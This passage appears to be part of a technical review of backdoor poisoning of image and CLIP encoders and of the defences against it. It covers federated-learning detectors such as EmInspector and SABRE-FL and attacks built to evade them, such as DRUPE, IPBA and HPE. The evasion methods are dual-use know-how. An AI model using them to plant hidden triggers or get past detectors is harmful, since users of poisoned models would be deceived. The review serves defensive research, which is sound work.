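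Jin and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in DINOv2. After users fine-tuned the altered encoder on clean medical images, 71.5% of triggered images were classified as the target class. That figure includes images that already belonged to the class. Of the images from other classes, the trigger moved 40.5% to the target. The backdoor stays hidden until fine-tuning, and DEFUSE uses DINOv2 without fine-tuning it, so this particular attack would probably not defeat DEFUSE. But a copy of a well-known encoder can still carry a backdoor, so a defender should get the reference encoder directly from its developers.

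Using several reference encoders should reduce the risk. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect embedding directly with those from other encoders, without generating an image. Large encoders tend to represent the same images as similar, even when different groups trained them separately. Chen and colleagues train a network on clean images to recognise whether a set of embeddings comes from the same image. A second version of the network repairs a suspect embedding by moving it towards one consistent with the reference embeddings. Across seven attacks on image-only encoders, repair cut the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%.

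They also tested an attacker who corrupts some of the references. With four clean references, the attack never succeeded after repair. The table shows how this changed with the number of clean references.

| Corrupted references | Success rate if SigLIP2 is among them | Success rate if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 46.2–78.2% | 0.0–0.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 67.9–96.0% | 3.9% |
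| 4 of 4 | 100.0% | – |

SigLIP2, an image-text encoder related to CLIP, mattered more than the other three references combined. The repair network evidently relied on it heavily, so the four references gave much less protection than they would have if weighted equally. The default version of the method uses only two references, and SigLIP2 is one of them.

### When the poisoned image really belongs to the target class

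All these methods look for a mismatch between an image and its embedding, but some poisoned samples don't have one. In the patch attack on image-only encoders, the attacker adds the trigger to real pictures of the target class. If that class is "lorikeet", the poisoned sample shows a lorikeet and has a lorikeet's embedding. A picture generated from that embedding will also show a lorikeet, so the two pictures will match under the reference encoder.

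A user who screens inputs to a trained encoder can safely miss a lorikeet image that contains the trigger, because the classifier would label it a lorikeet anyway. But someone cleaning a training set needs to catch these images, because they create the backdoor.

The usual patch attack on CLIP is easier to detect at both stages, because its false captions cause even the poisoned training images to have embeddings that don't match their content. This may be why DEFUSE found 92.6% of that poison in the 1% test without the classifier. The clean-label version should be much harder to detect because its captions are accurate, but it isn't one of the seven attacks *DEFUSE* covers.

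DEFUSE found 43.8% of the poison from the patch attack on the image-only encoder, more than four times what chance would give. If those samples were patched lorikeets, the trigger must have changed their embeddings enough to spoil some of the generated pictures. A trigger can therefore cause a detectable change in a poisoned sample's embedding even when the sample's class is right. The size of that change depends on how strongly the encoder responds to the trigger, and an attacker can try to reduce it.

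## Can a federated server find poisoned clients by comparing embeddings?

A federated server can feed the same picture to every encoder that clients send it in a round and compare the embeddings, but it is hard to know what a malicious client's embedding should look like.

### Why a search for outliers fails

Most defences for federated learning assume that malicious models differ from the honest majority. FLARE, a 2022 defence unrelated to the layer-by-layer study of the same name, compares the embeddings that the clients' models produce and removes outliers. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of embeddings differ as a whole. RFLBAT, also from 2022, instead reduces the models' weights to a few dimensions with PCA, then uses k-means to separate out the malicious models.

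Qian and colleagues found that both fail in federated self-supervised learning. Their t-SNE plot of 51 models suggested that the attackers' loss keeps the backdoored encoders in a tight group inside the range of the honest ones. This hardly weakens the backdoor, because it only has to change how the encoder treats triggered images. The weights also barely change.

Qian and colleagues also give a geometric reason for the tight group. For any three embeddings a, b and c, the angle between a and c is at most the sum of the other two angles, which means that

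$$s(a,c)\ge s(a,b)\,s(b,c)-\sqrt{1-s(a,b)^2}\,\sqrt{1-s(b,c)^2}$$

where s is cosine similarity. Let a and c be two malicious encoders' embeddings of the same clean photograph, and let b be the embedding of the attackers' reference image, which is nearly the same in both encoders. If a and c each have a similarity of 0.6 to b, their similarity to each other is at least −0.28. If the attack raises both values to 0.8, the minimum rises to 0.28.

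Qian and colleagues found that a backdoored encoder places other classes closer to the target class than a clean encoder does. This effect grows at first and then shrinks as training continues, probably because the encoder learns to rely more on the trigger and less on the rest of the image.

### How EmInspector works

EmInspector, their 2024 defence, looks for clients that agree with the others too well. In each round, the server does the following:

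1. Feed an inspection image x to every encoder it received.
2. For each client, add up the similarities between its embedding and those of all the other clients.
3. Take the mean and the median of these sums, and use the larger as the threshold.
4. Give a client +1 if its sum reaches the threshold and −1 if it doesn't.
5. Repeat for every inspection image. Remove the clients whose total is above zero and average the remaining models.

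With f_i as client i's encoder, the score and threshold are

$$d_i(x)=\sum_{j\neq i}s\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big),\qquad \hat d(x)=\max\big(\text{mean}_i\,d_i(x),\ \text{median}_i\,d_i(x)\big)$$

Suppose there are five clients, A to E, of which D and E are malicious, and each embedding has only two numbers. Each embedding is then an arrow on a plane, and the similarity of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. For the first image, D's and E's arrows point straight ahead, A's points 60° to the left, B's points 60° to the right and C's points 30° to the right.

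Client D has a similarity of 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.87 to C and 1 to E, for a sum of 2.87. Client A has a similarity of −0.5 to B, 0 to C and 0.5 to both D and E, for a sum of 0.5. The mean of the five sums is 2.04 and the median is 2.60, so the threshold is 2.60. C's sum equals the threshold, so C gets +1 along with D and E.

For the next two images, D and E still point straight ahead, but the honest clients swap directions.

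| Client | Sum, image 1 | Sum, image 2 | Sum, image 3 | Votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.50 | 2.60 | 1.37 | −1, +1, −1 | −1 |
| B, honest | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.60 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 |
| C, honest | 2.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| D, malicious | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 | +1, +1, +1 | 3 |
| E, malicious | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 | +1, +1, +1 | 3 |

Each honest client agrees with the others on one image but not on the rest, so the server uses the votes to keep all three and remove D and E. A search for outliers would have removed an honest client for every image.

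In this example, D and E get much of their scores from each other, but this matters less in a larger round. With two attackers among ten clients, an attacker's sum has nine terms: one from the other attacker and eight that measure how close the attacker is to the honest clients. EmInspector therefore mostly detects models that stay in the middle of the group, whichever image the server uses.

### Results against seven other defences

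The main experiments had 25 clients with 2,000 unlabelled images each, and 20% of the clients were malicious. For CIFAR-10, each client's images came from only two classes. The server picked ten clients per round, and they trained a ResNet-18 encoder with SimCLR. The attack began when the global encoder was nearly finished and lasted 30 rounds. EmInspector used 100 inspection images.

The table gives the attack success rates when all malicious clients used the same trigger.

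| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.89% | 99.53% | 75.25% |
| Krum | Keeps only the model closest to the others | 100% | 100% | 99.97% |
| Trimmed-Mean | Drops extreme values of each weight, then averages | 99.47% | 99.31% | 97.68% |
| FLTrust | Favours updates that resemble the server's own | 99.51% | 99.83% | 99.33% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients with similar updates | 100% | 100% | 86.63% |
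| FLAME | Limits the size of updates and adds noise | 99.40% | 92.94% | 94.30% |
| RFLBAT | Separates models with PCA and k-means | 99.80% | 99.18% | 97.34% |
| FLARE | Removes models with outlying embeddings | 100% | 99.81% | 100% |
| EmInspector | Removes models with overly typical embeddings | 17.71% | 8.78% | 0.21% |

With a clean encoder, the rates were 13.03%, 8.76% and 0.75%, so EmInspector removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The results were similar when each malicious client used a different piece of the trigger, when all clients had the same mix of classes, and with larger encoders.

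On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack did better against each of the seven older defences than against no defence. The comparison isn't exact, because the attackers in the defence tests first trained honestly for one of their ten epochs. But one would expect this result if the defences discarded honest outliers and so gave the attackers a larger share of the average. Krum may be the extreme case, because it makes the most central model the new global model, even if that model is malicious.

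FoolsGold also treats similarity as suspicious, but it failed. It compares the clients' weight updates, while EmInspector compares the embeddings their encoders produce for an image. What a method compares therefore seems to matter as much as whether it treats similarity or difference as suspicious.

### False alarms when nobody is attacking

EmInspector caught every malicious client in these tests, but it also removed honest ones, especially when there were few attackers or none.

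| Malicious clients | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients removed | Average votes, malicious | Average votes, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 35% | – | −5.2 |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 46.4 | −11.0 |
| 20% | 100% | 5% | 54.1 | −20.7 |
| 30% | 100% | 2.8% | 41.1 | −25.1 |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 45.9 | −39.9 |

The cause is the relative threshold. Some client always has the highest sum, and it gets +1 even if every client is honest. Attackers get most of these votes when they are present, but otherwise the votes go to honest clients, and a server with ten clients per round discards three or four good models each time. Using the mean alone as the threshold made this worse, removing 60% of honest clients.

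Accuracy fell only slightly in this experiment, from 71.06% to 70.64%. This may be partly because EmInspector removes the most typical honest models, and the remaining ones can largely replace their contribution. A search for outliers would be more likely to exclude a client with unusual data, such as the only hospital with pictures of a rare disease.

Requiring a higher vote total before removing a client might also help. Qian and colleagues report that wrongly removed clients always had totals below 10, while malicious clients always had totals above 40. If that also holds in rounds without attackers, a cut-off of 20 or 30 would avoid these false alarms and still catch the attackers. They didn't test this, but they did test a server that knows roughly how many clients are malicious. With 10% malicious clients, adjusting the threshold to that estimate reduced false alarms from 20% to 0%.

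The choice of inspection images mattered less. Ten images were enough for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 were enough for STL-10. Images of traffic signs worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, but random noise worked only when 40% of the clients were malicious.

### Attackers who know about EmInspector

Qian and colleagues tried three ways to make malicious clients less alike. In the first, each malicious client used a different reference image of the target class. In the second, each anchored its training to a different clean model. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and EmInspector applied, these two methods had attack success rates of 15.1% and 14.7%, about the same as for a clean encoder.

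The geometric argument for the tight group depends on all attackers sharing a reference embedding. Both changes weaken that assumption, yet detection barely worsened. This is further evidence that EmInspector relies mainly on how close the malicious models stay to all the other models.

In the third test, the attackers knew that EmInspector measures cosine similarity, so they trained the backdoor with two other loss functions. Both produced weak backdoors. Even without any defence, the attack succeeded at most 18.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the test provides little evidence about how well EmInspector works.

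None of these attackers trained directly against EmInspector's score. An attacker that does so is the most important case to test, because a malicious client can run EmInspector's calculation on its own images and fully controls its training loss. Until someone tests such an attacker, the claim that EmInspector resists adaptive attacks is weak.

### Does EmInspector hold up against later attacks?

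*BADFSS* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that makes the encoder group triggered images with the target class while keeping its attention to clean images in line with the global model's. With one malicious client among five, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 92.2% of the time when the server picked eight of 80 clients per round, always including the attacker. Zhang and colleagues didn't test EmInspector or activation clustering against the attack, so it is unknown how well either would work.

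The BADFSS backdoor also transferred poorly. *IPBA* reports that its success rate was 42–70% when the classifier's task used a different dataset from the one the encoder was trained on. *IPBA*'s own attack, from August 2025, uses a trigger too faint to notice and reached 93–100% on the same tasks.

In February 2026, Wang, Song and colleagues added an attack in *HPE* that is designed to need little poison and to last after the attacker has left. Both papers include tests against EmInspector.

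| Attack and training data | No defence | FLARE | EmInspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBA, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| IPBA, STL-10 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| HPE, CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| HPE, STL-10 | 99.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% |

The figures without a defence come from the main experiments and may be for a different classification task, so small differences mean little. But EmInspector clearly failed to stop either attack, and it did no better than FLARE in one of the four rows.

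The reason is less clear. A plausible explanation for HPE is that its malicious client still trains partly with the ordinary contrastive loss, so the client's embeddings of clean images may be about as scattered as an honest client's. IPBA is harder to explain, because it trains the encoder with essentially the same loss as the attack that EmInspector stopped. Its main novelty is the trigger, which EmInspector has no access to.

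The test conditions may account for part of the difference. The IPBA and HPE tests used five clients with one attacker, so there was no second attacker with matching embeddings. They also poisoned only 1% of the data, whereas Qian and colleagues' attackers put the trigger on all their images, which probably shifts the embeddings of clean images more. The lack of a second attacker can't be the whole explanation, because EmInspector caught every attacker in a test with 10% malicious clients, where a round of ten contains only about one attacker on average.

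Mistakes also do more harm when a round has few clients. If five clients hold equal amounts of data, the attacker's model makes up 20% of the average. If EmInspector removes two honest clients and keeps the attacker, that share rises to 33%.

Neither paper reports how often EmInspector flagged the malicious client, or whether the same implementation could still stop the original attack, so a poorly configured copy of EmInspector could explain their results. The two papers share most of their authors, one of whom also worked on BADFSS. The results are a strong reason not to rely on EmInspector alone, but an independent group should repeat them before anyone concludes that the signal has disappeared.

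Activation clustering flagged the wrong class for both attacks, as it had for Li and colleagues. This failure matters less for a federated server, which couldn't run activation clustering anyway because the method needs the poisoned images and their labels.

A server also has to catch the attacker almost every time. IPBA still succeeded 77.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker acted in only one round out of 16. The backdoor can remain after the attacker leaves. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of Qian and colleagues' attack fell from 95.8% to 58.7% in the 100 rounds after the malicious clients left, while HPE's fell only from 99.4% to 96.1%. EmInspector removes malicious models as they arrive but does not repair a global encoder that already contains a backdoor.

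### Comparing how models arrange a set of images

EmInspector compares two clients' embeddings of the same picture directly. An alternative is to compare how each client's model arranges a whole set of pictures. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, developed a detector that works this way:

1. Run 100 clean images of each class through a client's model.
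2. Calculate the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of images. For ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances.
3. Compare two clients by the Pearson distance between their lists, which is 1 minus the correlation.
4. Give each client a local outlier factor, the measure that SLOF simplifies, and remove those above a threshold, typically 1.5.
5. Recalculate the scores for the remaining clients and repeat until none exceeds the threshold.

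Suppose the server uses three pictures. In one client's model, the distance is 0.2 between the cat and the dog, 0.9 between the cat and the aeroplane, and 0.8 between the dog and the aeroplane. A second client's distances are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.9. The Pearson distance between these two clients is 0, because both models arrange the pictures in the same way. A third client, whose model has moved the cat towards the aeroplane, has distances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Its Pearson distance from the first client is about 1.84, close to the maximum of 2.

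The comparison gives the same result if one model's outputs are a rotated version of another's, and it also works for models whose outputs differ in length. Step 5 is there because several malicious clients can hide one another. Once the server removes the most obvious ones, the rest have mostly honest neighbours and stand out more.

The detector did very well on five image and text datasets, with ten clients, up to 40% of them malicious. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.98 when all clients had similar data and 0.97 when they didn't. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest clients. When used as a defence during training with 40% malicious clients, it kept attack success rates at or below 4.9%.

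But all of these models were classifiers trained with labels. Zhang and colleagues found that honest clients formed a dense group with malicious ones scattered around it, while Qian and colleagues saw the opposite. If the distances between a self-supervised encoder's embeddings follow the same pattern as the embeddings themselves, a search for outliers would flag honest clients here too. Nobody seems to have tested this, though comparing how embeddings are arranged could reveal changes that comparing single pictures misses.

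They also argue that an attacker who imitates honest clients to avoid detection would make the backdoor too weak to matter, but they didn't test this. Qian and colleagues' attack is a counterexample for self-supervised encoders, because its models stayed within the range of honest clients' models and the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

### When there is no server

In decentralised learning, participants send models directly to their neighbours, and nobody sees all of them. A participant with three neighbours has too few models for a reliable average or median. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called ARGUS, in which neighbours compare reconstructed triggers instead of embeddings. Each participant searches a received model for a small pattern that pushes images into one class. If it finds one, it compares the pattern with what the sender's other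 neighbours found. A real trigger should look similar in everyone's reconstruction, while false alarms look like unrelated noise.

The cross-check reduced false alarms. When participants had very different data, relying on each participant's findings alone meant rejecting 82% of all updates, and checking those findings with neighbours lowered this to 14%. With two attackers among 16 participants, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.0% to 6.9%.

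Biswas and colleagues tested only classifiers trained with labels. Their search for a trigger also needs class outputs, which an encoder doesn't have. DECREE can reconstruct triggers from encoders without class outputs, but it doesn't seem ready for this role. It flags an encoder when the reconstructed trigger's score is below 0.1, and IPBA's encoders scored between 0.19 and 0.37, so it didn't flag them. If all the neighbours miss the trigger, they have nothing to compare.

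## Can poisoned data be spotted in embeddings that clients share?

A federated server that receives only models must infer from them whether a client's data are poisoned. If the clients also send embeddings of their training images, the server can search the embeddings for poisoned samples, much as someone cleaning a central dataset would. CLIP suits this approach because every client can run the same unchanged image encoder, which makes their embeddings comparable.

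### Federated prompt learning

Zero-shot classification with CLIP depends on the wording of sentences such as "A photo of a cat". Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with a few vectors, called the prompt, and adjusts them by training on labelled pictures. If V is the prompt and c_i is the name of class i, the model assigns image x to class i with probability

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(V,c_i))/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(V,c_j))/\tau)}$$

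Here f is CLIP's image encoder and g is its text encoder. Both stay frozen, so training changes only V. Khan and colleagues use a prompt of four vectors, or about 2,000 numbers, while CLIP has more than 100 million parameters. Federated prompt learning works like federated averaging, except that the clients and the server exchange only prompts.

A malicious client can't alter the image encoder, but it can find a trigger that already moves pictures towards the target class in CLIP's embedding space, then train its prompt to strengthen the effect. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one such trigger on object photographs. It succeeded 49.8% of the time when no client had trained the prompt to respond to it, and 90.4% when one client in 20 had. Removing every malicious client would therefore not fully stop such an attack.

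The full attack still had success rates of 96.6–98.3% across three datasets against eight defences that examine only the uploaded prompts. This is a good reason to examine the images' embeddings as well.

### How SABRE-FL scores clients

SABRE-FL, which Khan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, does this in five steps:

1. Before training starts, the server adds noise triggers to some images from a public dataset, Caltech-101, and embeds clean and triggered images with CLIP.
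2. It trains a small network to distinguish the two kinds of embedding.
3. In each round, every client sends embeddings of its training images along with its prompt.
4. The server runs the detector on these embeddings and calculates the share that it flags for each client.
5. The server drops the m clients with the highest shares and averages the other prompts. The number m is its estimate of how many clients are malicious.

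The detector was over 90% accurate on datasets it hadn't trained on, and a client is easier to judge than a single image because the results can be averaged over all of the client's embeddings. Suppose the detector flags 90% of poisoned embeddings and 10% of clean ones. It would then flag about 10% of an honest client's embeddings, but 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of the embeddings from a client that has poisoned a quarter of its images.

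When only 5% of the images are poisoned, the share drops to 14%. If each client sends 100 embeddings, chance alone makes honest clients' shares vary by about 3 percentage points, and the highest share among six honest clients would typically reach 14% too.

The main experiments used five datasets, and a quarter of the clients were malicious. The table gives the attack success rates. Median takes the middle value across clients for each number in the prompts, and norm bounding limits the size of each client's update.

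| Defence | Flowers | Pets | Textures | Aircraft | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 93.9% | 20.6% |
| Trimmed-Mean | 12.3% | 5.6% | 31.0% | 83.1% | 6.4% |
| Median | 10.4% | 5.3% | 28.1% | 79.4% | 5.5% |
| Norm bounding | 22.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 86.2% | 17.2% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| SABRE-FL | 1.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

SABRE-FL had the lowest rate on every dataset and reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 1.3 percentage points. But its lead over FLAME was only 1.3–3.4 points, except on aircraft, where it was 8.8. FLAME doesn't need embeddings, so sharing them gave a fairly small improvement.

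### A gap is not enough

Khan and colleagues support the detector with a lemma that assumes a consistent gap, ‖z − z*‖ > ε, between the embedding z of a clean image and the embedding z* of the same image with the trigger. If the detector also makes almost no errors on the auxiliary dataset, they expect it to work on new clients that use noise triggers.

A trigger shifts an image's embedding, but the detector receives the embedding of either the clean or the altered version, not both, so it cannot measure the shift. Suppose each embedding is a single number, ten clean images have embeddings 0 through 9, and the trigger adds 1 to each. The triggered embeddings are then 1 through 10, and nine of them match those of clean images.

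Detection works only if the embeddings of triggered images fall in regions where embeddings of clean images are rare. Low error on Caltech-101 is evidence that this holds for that dataset, but only experiments can show whether it holds for others.

The results on new datasets are encouraging. With a detector trained on flowers instead of Caltech-101, the attack's success rates were 0.2–6.1%. Halving or doubling the strength of the trigger noise also made little difference, except that double-strength noise still succeeded on 17.2% of aircraft pictures. But all these triggers were faint noise, like those the detector was trained on. The experiments didn't test SABRE-FL against Zhai and colleagues' trigger, which is a patch in the corner of the image.

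### Choosing how many clients to remove

SABRE-FL removes m clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. In Khan and colleagues' tests, removing one or two extra honest clients because m was too high barely changed accuracy on most datasets. Leaving attackers in because m was too low did more harm. On the texture dataset, the attack success rate rose from 11.3% with one remaining attacker to 25.5% with four.

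With two attackers left in, the rates were 7.2% on pets and 14.1% on textures. Khan and colleagues report the same rates for SABRE-FL in a larger test with 32 clients, of which eight would be malicious. This suggests that the detector missed two of the eight.

Ranking clients makes little sense if most of them hold some poisoned samples. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a study of language models, also points out that even a malicious client's data are mostly clean, so removing the client wastes clean data. Its method looks for individual poisoned samples instead and found 92–100% of them.

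### Uneven data

Clients in federated learning often hold very different data. Khan and colleagues simulated this by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α makes the mixes more uneven. The table shows attack success rates on two datasets.

| α | Aircraft, no defence | Aircraft, SABRE-FL | Food, no defence | Food, SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
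| 0.9 | 86.7% | 0.1% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.7 | 85.0% | 33.0% | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 85.7% | 4.4% | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| 0.3 | 86.7% | 83.9% | 71.6% | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.3% | 89.6% | 56.7% | 37.3% |

For aircraft at α = 0.1, the attack was more successful with SABRE-FL than without it. False alarms are a likely reason. If an honest client holds only a few classes and the detector often flags clean images of those classes, that client can rank as more suspicious than an attacker. Removing it gives the attackers a larger share of the average. EmInspector's mistakes can have the same effect.

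Khan and colleagues present these results as further evidence of robustness. I doubt the results show that for the more uneven mixes, where the defence was erratic on aircraft and food and made almost no difference on textures.

### Clients choose what they send

EmInspector's server computes embeddings itself, using the encoders that clients upload. SABRE-FL's server receives embeddings that clients have computed and has no images to check them against, so a malicious client could train its prompt on triggered images but send embeddings of clean ones.

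Khan and colleagues describe no safeguard against attackers who falsify or withhold embeddings, and the attackers in their simulations submit genuine ones. Their results therefore measure how well the server recognises poisoned samples when it receives their true embeddings. A better detector would not help the server find samples whose true embeddings it never receives.

### Does partial overlap defeat the detector?

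The attack in *BadPromptFL* is a harder case than Khan and colleagues' own attack. Its malicious clients pool their triggers after every round. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and uneven data, its success rate ranged from 68.2% to 99.5% across eight datasets. Existing defences worked inconsistently. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the defence FoolsGold cut the success rate to 0.4% on satellite pictures but left it at 77.8% on Caltech-101.

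Khan and colleagues saw a clear divide between clean and triggered embeddings in their t-SNE plots. Zhang and colleagues report that most triggered images separated from the clean ones in their own t-SNE plots, but some remained among them. They think these images did not separate because an image's original content still influences its embedding.

Partial overlap between poisoned and clean embeddings is a serious problem for filtering out single images, but less so for filtering out clients. Suppose half of the poisoned embeddings overlap with clean ones. If the detector flags only 10% of that half, the same rate as for clean embeddings, and the usual 90% of the other half, it flags 50% of the poison overall. In *BadPromptFL*, attackers train on each clean image and a triggered copy of it, so half of their embeddings would be poisoned. The detector would then flag 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% =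 30% of an attacker's embeddings, compared with 10% of an honest client's.

The overlap alone probably wouldn't hide these attackers, as long as they sent genuine embeddings. But we can't read the true proportions from a t-SNE plot, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test SABRE-FL.

### Grouping clients by their embeddings

A server can also compare clients' embeddings with one another, without any examples of poison. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025), in *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, do this to find clients with similar data and train a separate model for each group. Their method, EMD-CFL, uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that one set of points must move to become the other. For two sets of n embeddings, it is

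$$W(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\rVert$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing the points. If one client's embeddings are 0, 1 and 2 and another's are 1, 2 and 3, each point moves by 1 and the distance is 1. The distance from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 5 is also 1, because one point moves by 3 and the others stay put.

EMD-CFL compares each pair of clients as follows:

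1. The two clients exchange encoders, and each embeds its own images with both.
2. Each client also measures the distance between its own training and validation images, as a reference for how much similar data normally differ.
3. The server calculates the distance between the two clients' embeddings under each encoder and subtracts the matching client's reference distance.
4. It links the clients if both results are below a tolerance, usually 0.025, and forms groups from these links.

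Two of the tests used backdoor features. In the CIFAR-10 test, five clients held pictures from five classes, five held pictures from the other five classes, and five held the same classes as the first group but with a 3 × 3 pixel patch on every image, whose colour depended on the class. In the handwritten-digit test, the malicious clients' digits were green, and the shade depended on the digit.

EMD-CFL recovered the groups perfectly in both tests, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00, where random grouping would score 0. The next best method scored 0.53 on CIFAR-10. Separating the groups also protected the honest clients, whose accuracy was 97.8% on clean images and 97.7% on images with misleading patches. With a method that failed to separate the groups, their accuracy fell from 92.4% on clean images to 39.9% on patched ones.

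Here a third of the clients were malicious, and all of their images carried the feature. A hidden attack would alter far fewer images. If an attacker alters only 1% of its images and their embeddings move by a distance d, its earth mover's distance to any other client changes by at most 0.01d, which could easily fall within the tolerance. The server also compares at most 512 embeddings per client, of which about five would be poisoned.

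EMD-CFL also doesn't label the groups it forms. It separates photographs from sketches just as it separates clean images from patched ones, so a separate group isn't evidence of an attack. Like SABRE-FL, it relies on clients to embed the data they actually train on.

### The privacy cost

Federated learning is meant to keep data with the clients, but SABRE-FL requires them to send a 512-number embedding of every training image. A client with 800 images would send about 410,000 numbers on top of its 2,000-number prompt. Khan and colleagues argue that this reveals little, because the embeddings are compressed and CLIP's frozen encoder is never trained on the clients' images. They acknowledge that data-reconstruction attacks are a developing concern.

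Freezing the encoder may make it easier for the server to recover content from clients' embeddings, because the server has the same encoder and can train a recovery model on embeddings of any number of public images.

In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered information about what images showed from their embeddings, without access to the encoder. They took single embeddings from four systems, including CLIP, and converted them to another embedding space with a linear map. They then retrieved descriptive tags and generated rough images, which vision-language models analysed. From the rough images alone, these models identified nearly half of the objects they had found in the originals. A server could therefore learn that a picture shows a patient in a hospital bed without reconstructing the patient's face.

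Finer detail is harder to recover from a single vector. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) generated images from frozen CLIP features that preserved people's poses, skin tone, approximate age and expressions, but it used a separate vector for each part of the picture. Features from later layers also tend to reveal less. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), the quality of one attack's reconstructions fell from 27.9 to 17.9 decibels between the earliest and latest of three layers. SABRE-FL's embeddings come from the end of the encoder, so they should leak less detail than most of the features in these studies.

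Sharing only prompts isn't completely private either. In *MIP*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed training images from the gradients used to update CLIP prompts. Embeddings still give the server a more convenient record, with one entry per image.

In EMD-CFL, each pair of clients shares a secret random projection that hides their embeddings from the server. The projection nearly preserves distances, so the server can still compare the clients. However, either client could reveal the projection to the server. SABRE-FL in its current form can't use this protection because its detector needs ordinary CLIP embeddings.

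A simpler change might be to send SABRE-FL's detector to the clients and have each report only the fraction of its embeddings that the detector flags. A dishonest client could lie about that fraction, but it can already lie about its embeddings. Attackers would see the detector, but they could train a similar one anyway because CLIP and Caltech-101 are public. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

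## What happens when attackers make poisoned embeddings look clean?

BadEncoder's triggered images form a tight group far from the clean data. Later attacks try to remove that signal. Those that target self-supervised encoders are often tested against Beatrix, a detector that catches almost all of BadEncoder's triggered inputs.

### How Beatrix works

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a detector designed for backdoored classifiers whose trigger differs from image to image. Such triggers can leave triggered and clean images with nearly the same average embedding, which defeats detectors like SCAn that look for two separate centres. Beatrix instead checks which features are active together.

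Let v be the output of one layer, with a row for each feature channel and a column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix of order p is

$$G^p=\left(v^p\,(v^p)^{T}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the powers apply to each entry separately. An entry is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose that channel 1 outputs (3, 0) and channel 2 outputs (0, 3). Their first-order entry is 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. If channel 2 outputs (3, 0) instead, the entry becomes 9, although neither channel's average has changed. Higher orders give more weight to strong responses.

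The detector works as follows:

1. Compute the Gram matrices of a few clean images, 30 per class in the main tests.
2. For each entry, find the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. Treat anything within 10 MADs of the median as normal.
3. For a new input, measure how far each entry falls outside its normal range, as a fraction of the nearer limit. Average this over all entries.
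4. Flag the input if the average exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

If an entry has a median of 5 and a MAD of 0.2, its normal range is 3 to 7. A value of 6 adds nothing to the score, while a value of 14 adds (14 − 7)/7 = 1.

Ma and colleagues also applied Beatrix directly to the embeddings of two encoders backdoored with BadEncoder. At a 1% false positive rate, Beatrix detected 99.8% of triggered inputs to an ImageNet encoder and 100% of those to CLIP's encoder.

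Beatrix may need only a simple check to judge these embeddings. If an embedding is a single column of positive numbers, every order of the Gram matrix gives the same entry, v_i v_j, so the higher orders add nothing and Beatrix only checks for unusual products of two embedding values. BadEncoder makes such products likely. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found that BadEncoder's triggered embeddings had a few values above 1, while almost all clean values were smaller.

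### DRUPE and INACTIVE against Beatrix

Tao and colleagues designed their attack, DRUPE (2024), to spread triggered images across the target class's region of embedding space. They compared it with BadEncoder on nine combinations of training data and task. With BadEncoder, pairs of triggered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.33 for pairs of clean images. With DRUPE, the averages were 0.39 for triggered images and 0.31 for clean ones.

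The sliced-Wasserstein distance between the clean and triggered embeddings, relative to the spread of the clean data, fell from 12.27 to 0.77. This metric projects both sets of embeddings onto many single directions and averages the earth mover's distances along them.

However, an average over random directions can hide a large gap in one of them. In 512 dimensions, a gap of 10 along a single axis adds only about 0.35 to the average. The small distance is therefore good evidence that DRUPE removed the obvious separation, but it doesn't rule out a difference that some detector could find.

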